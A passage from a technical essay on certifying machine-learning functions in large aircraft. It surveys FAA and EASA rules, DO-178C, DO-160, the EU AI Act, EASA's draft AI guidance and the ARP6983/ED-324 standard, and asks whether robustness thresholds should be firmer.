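For large aeroplanes, the US rule 25.1309 and its European counterpart cover all equipment, whether or not it uses machine learning. They require failures to be rarer the more harm they could do. Other rules cover particular sensors. In the US, for example, angle-of-attack sensors on newly designed airliners must be heated or otherwise protected against heavy rain, icing and ice crystals.

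The FAA and EASA accept industry standards such as DO-178C as ways to comply with the law. The standards are not law themselves, and an applicant (the company seeking approval) may propose another way to comply.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires high-risk systems to have sufficiently representative training data and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. These requirements don't apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 of the Act amended EU aviation law so that future aviation rules must take them into account.

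EASA responded with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, and took comments on it from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet responded to those comments.

The proposal is a general framework, and the rules for each area of aviation are meant to follow. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that EASA would publish a second proposal for those rules in 2026. On 2 December, EASA's public list of consultations did not include it. The three numbered 2026 proposals on the list concern aerodromes, environmental protection and the certification of large aeroplanes.

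The industry standard is also late. SAE International, an American engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, are writing it jointly, as ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides from that August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Reports with supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027.

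Fateh Kaakai, whose data categories appeared earlier, is one of the group's two chairs, and David Redman of AVSI edits the document. The final standard may well resemble their earlier work. Even after publication, the FAA and EASA must each recognise the standard before it becomes an accepted way to comply.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Does it bind an applicant? |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness rules such as 25.1309 | In force | Yes |
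| ARP4754, ARP4761, DO-160, DO-178C | Published | No, but authorities accept them as ways to comply |
| EU AI Act, high-risk requirements | In force, with phased application | Not directly; future aviation rules must take them into account |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 | Not by itself; EASA can refer to it in a certification project |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 | No |
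| NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed; no final text known | No |
| Second EASA proposal | Not on the public list | No |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft when last listed, in October | No |

Research reports have no legal force, even when an authority pays for or publishes them. Examples are the *Machine Learning Application Approval* study, which EASA managed, and the General Electric study of runway alignment, which the FAA published. Some documents from standards bodies are also only informative. For example, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024) defines terms and is explicitly not intended to provide guidance or objectives.

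### What existing practice already covers

#### System safety assessment

A system safety assessment starts from the harm a failure could do and works back to its causes. For large aeroplanes, the usual limits are about one failure per billion flight hours if the effects are catastrophic and one per 10 million if they are hazardous. Engineers combine the failure rates of individual parts in a fault tree and look for events that could disable several parts at once. ARP4761 describes these methods, which suit sensor failures well.

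They are much less suited to errors that a network makes when every part works. Suppose a camera function is allowed to give a hazardously wrong position at most once in 10 million hours. If the camera develops a misleading fault once in a million hours and a monitor misses one in 20 of these faults, an undetected fault occurs once in 20 million hours, which meets the limit.

Suppose the network also misplaces the runway on one in 10,000 landings when the camera is working, and each flight lasts two hours. The network then gives one wrong position per 20,000 flight hours, a thousand times the rate of the undetected camera faults. Engineers have no rate to enter for this error in a conventional fault tree, because no part has failed and they don't assign failure rates to software. Adding a second computer with the same network doesn't help, because both copies compute the same wrong position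 from the same picture.

#### Environmental qualification

DO-160, published in Europe as ED-14, contains laboratory tests of equipment for heat, vibration, moisture, dust, ice, lightning, radio interference and other conditions. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists a new edition, ED-14H, as under development.

The tests show whether equipment keeps meeting its own performance specification. Passing them is good evidence that vibration won't degrade a camera, but the specification may allow more blur than the network can handle. Suppose it allows 2 pixels, and the camera passes with 1.9. If this blur affects the network's distance estimate in the same way as the smeared runway in the earlier example, an aircraft 3 kilometres from the runway will be placed about 180 metres too close. The tests would miss this error because they don't run the network on the camera's images.

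These tests also cover only the conditions around the equipment itself. An icing test can put ice on the camera housing, but it can't show what happens when snow is on the runway in front of the camera.

The test conditions in DO-160 can still make noise tests more realistic. For example, one category calls for the temperature to change by at least 10 °C a minute, while the accelerometers in the Smart-ADAHRS simulation warmed by 120 °C a minute.

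#### Normal-range and robustness tests of software

DO-178C calls for two kinds of test case. Normal-range tests use valid inputs, including values at the limits. Robustness tests use abnormal inputs and conditions, such as out-of-range values, an abnormal start-up or failures in incoming data. They therefore already include sensor dropouts and impossible pressure readings.

To keep the number of tests manageable, engineers divide the inputs into equivalence classes, which are groups that the program should treat alike, and test a few members of each. In a conventional air data computer, every pressure difference from 0 to 10,000 pascals might go through the same formula. A few tests are then good evidence that the program handles the whole range correctly, because an engineer can read the code and confirm that it doesn't treat a value such as 4,000 pascals differently.

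Testers have much less reason to trust such a grouping when they test a neural network. A black-and-white picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. A picture of a snowy runway, a blurred picture and a frozen frame all contain only valid values, so a tester who defined the classes by range alone would put them in the same class as a clear picture.

Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either. The code for a simple network is mostly loops of multiplications and additions, so processing one picture can run nearly all of it. The behaviour that matters depends on the weights, which are data rather than code. The tests could miss an error on a snowy runway even if the network had none of the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" that EUROCAE attributes to AI systems and always gave the same answer for the same picture.

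### The objectives in EASA's concept paper

In Issue 2 of the concept paper, EASA lists objectives meant to fill these gaps and follows many of them with methods it expects to accept. EASA describes this guidance as usable but not definitive, and warns that the paper does not guarantee final approval. Until formal rules exist, the agency can refer to the guidance in a Certification Review Item, which records how one certification project will handle a particular issue.

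#### Operating conditions and data

Developers have to define the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD) and trace them to the operational domain of the whole system. They also set requirements for the data's origin, accuracy, labelling, completeness and representativeness, and for the independence of the training and test sets. Once they have the data, they check that the data sets and the ODD are appropriate.

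EASA also expects evidence that verification has left no safety-relevant gaps in its coverage of the ODD. One method it suggests is to divide the parameter space into small boxes and check how much data each box contains and how stable the model is there. But there can be hundreds of millions of boxes, as the earlier calculation with 12 parameters showed.

#### Stability and robustness

One objective is that the learning algorithm should be stable, meaning that a small change to the training data should not change the trained model much. Suppose developers train the airspeed network on ten flights, then retrain it without one of them. If its estimate for a given set of readings changes from 70.1 to 70.2 metres per second, that flight mattered little, but a change to 74 means the estimate in those conditions depends heavily on a single flight. Developers should then be wary of that estimate,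 even if the network scores well on average.

Another objective requires developers to verify that the trained model is stable across the whole ODD, meaning that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. EASA gives sensor noise as one example of such a change. A separate objective covers robustness in adverse conditions, including edge and corner cases.

Developers then repeat the stability and robustness checks on the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. Converting the trained model to this version can change its output. For example, if the conversion rounds pressures between 0 and 10,000 pascals to 256 levels, the levels are about 39 pascals apart, which is about 1 metre per second of airspeed at 30 metres per second. When the pressure is close to the boundary between two levels, noise of only a pascal or two could make the output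 jump back and forth by that much.

#### Monitoring

The concept paper also calls for the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the limits for which developers have established the model's performance. These limits include the distribution of the inputs as well as their range.

One input is enough to detect an out-of-range value, but detecting a change in distribution takes many flights. In the invented ODD for the runway camera, snow was expected on 3% of landings, so one snowy landing is normal. In 200 landings we would expect about six, give or take two or three, so 24 would be strong evidence that operations had changed. An onboard monitor that checks pictures one at a time would miss the change, and the operator would need records from the whole fleet to detect it.

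### From the concept paper to the proposed specifications

NPA 2025-07 builds on Issue 2, as planned in *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking. It differs mainly in legal purpose and form. EASA wrote the introduction to Issue 2 when the AI Act was still a proposal, and the NPA responds directly to the adopted Act.

The concept paper puts objectives and anticipated methods in one document, while the NPA separates them. Its detailed specifications define what an applicant should achieve, its acceptable means of compliance describe ways to achieve it, and its guidance material explains both. Applicants can therefore propose a different method without disputing the objective. The specifications would gain force through the aviation rules that refer to them, so the missing second proposal matters.

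The scope has changed less. Like Issue 2, the NPA covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). These levels describe how a system shares work and authority with people and are separate from the A-to-E levels for failure severity. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as high-level and independent of any technology. Such requirements can call for robustness, but they can't specify how much noise, in pascals, an airspeed network must tolerate.

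According to EASA (2026), the proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also adds Level 3, advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. Level 3 systems would need a different response to a failed sensor, because they could no longer disengage and hand over to a pilot on board.

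In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggested questions for regulators to ask applicants, including whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions and how the applicant will detect data drift after deployment. EASA also argues that a tool needs qualification if a safety-related activity relies on its output without independent verification. Software that marks runway corners in training images could well be such a tool. If it places every corner two pixels too far left, the network will learn the same error, and a test set labelled by the same software won't reveal it.

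### Different meanings of stability and robustness

| Source | Stability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | No separate property for this purpose | Correct operation despite abnormal inputs and conditions |
| AVSI | No separate property for this purpose | Tolerance of outputs to variations in inputs |
| EASA's concept paper | For a model, small input changes cause small output changes; for a learning algorithm, small changes to the training data change the model little | Performance maintained under all foreseeable conditions; for a model, this includes stability |
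| Cofer | Response to small disturbances around training points | Response near the boundary of the ODD |

These differences affect which tests people think they have agreed to. If the ODD includes fog, EASA treats a test in thick fog as a test of robustness in adverse conditions. A software engineer who follows DO-178C could call it a normal-range test, because fog is a permitted condition and every pixel has a valid value. The same engineer might expect a robustness test to use a corrupted picture file, which would not show how the system performs in fog. In Airbus's tests for NADIR, a robust monitor is one that raises no false alarms.

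A requirement that a model "shall be robust" is close to useless unless it also specifies what variation the model must tolerate, how large that variation can be and the largest acceptable error. It should also state whether it applies to the trained model, the inference model or the complete system.

### American research on evidence

The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It is a plan, not a set of requirements, and it distinguishes systems that finish learning before use from those that keep learning during use. Researchers have made more detailed proposals.

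The General Electric study by Paul and colleagues applies the Overarching Properties, three properties that an FAA-supported group developed as an alternative to following a long list of prescribed activities. *Intent* means the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want. *Correctness* means the product does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions. *Innocuity* means anything in the product beyond the defined behaviour has no unacceptable effect.

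The properties help to locate the source of a problem such as the narrow runway that makes an aircraft seem a kilometre farther away than it is. If the airline uses runways 30 metres wide and the requirements didn't cover them, the fault lies in intent. If the requirements did cover them and the network still gets the distance wrong, the fault lies in correctness. More tests against the written requirements would help only in the second case.

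Innocuity is the hardest of the three to show for a network. In ordinary software, engineers can look for code that no requirement calls for and remove it or show that it is harmless. If a network has learned to report some taxiways as runways, engineers can't find separate code for that error, because the same weights also detect real runways. Correctness is also difficult to show because no finite set of tests can cover every foreseeable condition, so an applicant must argue that the tested conditions represent the rest.

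The 2024 NASA recommendations by Agogino and colleagues address the evidence for such an argument. They cover the model together with its supporting routines, so evidence about the network alone would be incomplete. Researchers wrote the recommendations, so an applicant who followed them would still have to persuade the FAA.

### Requirements for each cause of variation

The table compares how five sources of requirements or guidance treat AVSI's three causes. "Named" means the source addresses the cause directly, and "implied" means a broader requirement includes it. "Applicant" means the applicant proposes the acceptance threshold.

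| Cause | System safety assessment | DO-160 | DO-178C | EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Implied; applicant | Implied by vibration, heat and interference tests; limit from the equipment's specification | Implied as normal input; applicant | Named under model stability; applicant | Implied by robustness; no numerical limit |
| Degraded or failed sensor | Named as equipment failure; probability limit depends on severity | Implied, since the tests look for equipment that degrades or fails; limit from the equipment's specification | Named as failure of incoming data; applicant | Implied by non-normal conditions; applicant | Named as faults; no numerical limit |
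| New condition | Implied by foreseeable conditions; no established failure rate for the model | Not covered, apart from the equipment's own surroundings | Implied by abnormal conditions; applicant | Named under representative data and monitoring; applicant | Named under representative data; no numerical limit |

None of the five mentions all three causes, although each cause appears in at least one of them. The weakest point is probably the boundary between the safety assessment and the work on the model. The software team could test the network with noise and representative flights, and assume the safety assessment covers failed sensors. The safety team could calculate how often two angle-of-attack vanes freeze together, and assume the software team has checked how the network responds. EASA expects the safety assessment to address the peculiarities of machine learning, which should close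 this gap, but only if someone is responsible for passing information about sensor faults from one team to the other.

The table has few fixed limits. The clearest is the permitted probability of a failure, which applies to the whole aircraft function. The applicant has to work out what that limit means for the model's noise tolerance, fault response and data coverage.

### Should the thresholds be firmer?

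EASA wants its framework to be a "flexible and solid foundation for future adaptation" (quoted in Bailey). There are good technical reasons for the flexibility. One limit for every airspeed network would be too strict in some uses and too lenient in others, because an error of 5 metres per second may be harmless in cruise and dangerous just above the stall. Developers could also train for a fixed noise test by adding exactly that noise to their training data, and passing would then be weak evidence of how the network handles noise in a real aircraft.

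The methods are also still changing. For instance, the published Cramér's V values for the encounter data appeared to be about ten times too small. If a regulation had set the pass mark at 0.2, poor data would have passed until someone corrected both the calculation and the rule.

The applicant proposes both the test and the limit, and small choices can decide the result. Suppose an airspeed network is allowed an error of at most 1 metre per second from sensor noise, which corresponds to about 37 pascals at 30 metres per second. The network passes if one applicant sets the largest disturbance at two standard deviations of the sensor's noise, or 30 pascals, but fails if another sets it at three, or 45 pascals. Both applicants could say they had verified model stability across the operational design domain.

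Flexibility also creates a lot of work for the authority, which has to judge each applicant's choices. EASA sensibly recommends early, non-binding technical discussions to avoid "late surprises", but these favour large companies with experienced certification staff and work less well when the authority has few machine-learning specialists. Developers also have to fill gaps in the guidance themselves, as Werner and colleagues did with their ODD table.

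Halldale quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as rejecting the idea that the label "AI" justifies less control or understanding. This is a fair objection to any threshold that an applicant chose mainly because the network could meet it, though it doesn't settle what the threshold should be.

A standard for learned functions could reach a reasonable compromise by following DO-160, which standardises how to run a test and largely leaves the performance limit to the equipment's specification. It could require tests with noise recorded in the aircraft, tests with a minimum set of sensor faults, including two failed sensors that agree with each other, and results from airports withheld from training. The safety assessment of the particular aircraft would still determine the acceptable error. The minimum set of faults would need regular additions from incident reports,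 since applicants would be tempted to treat it as complete.
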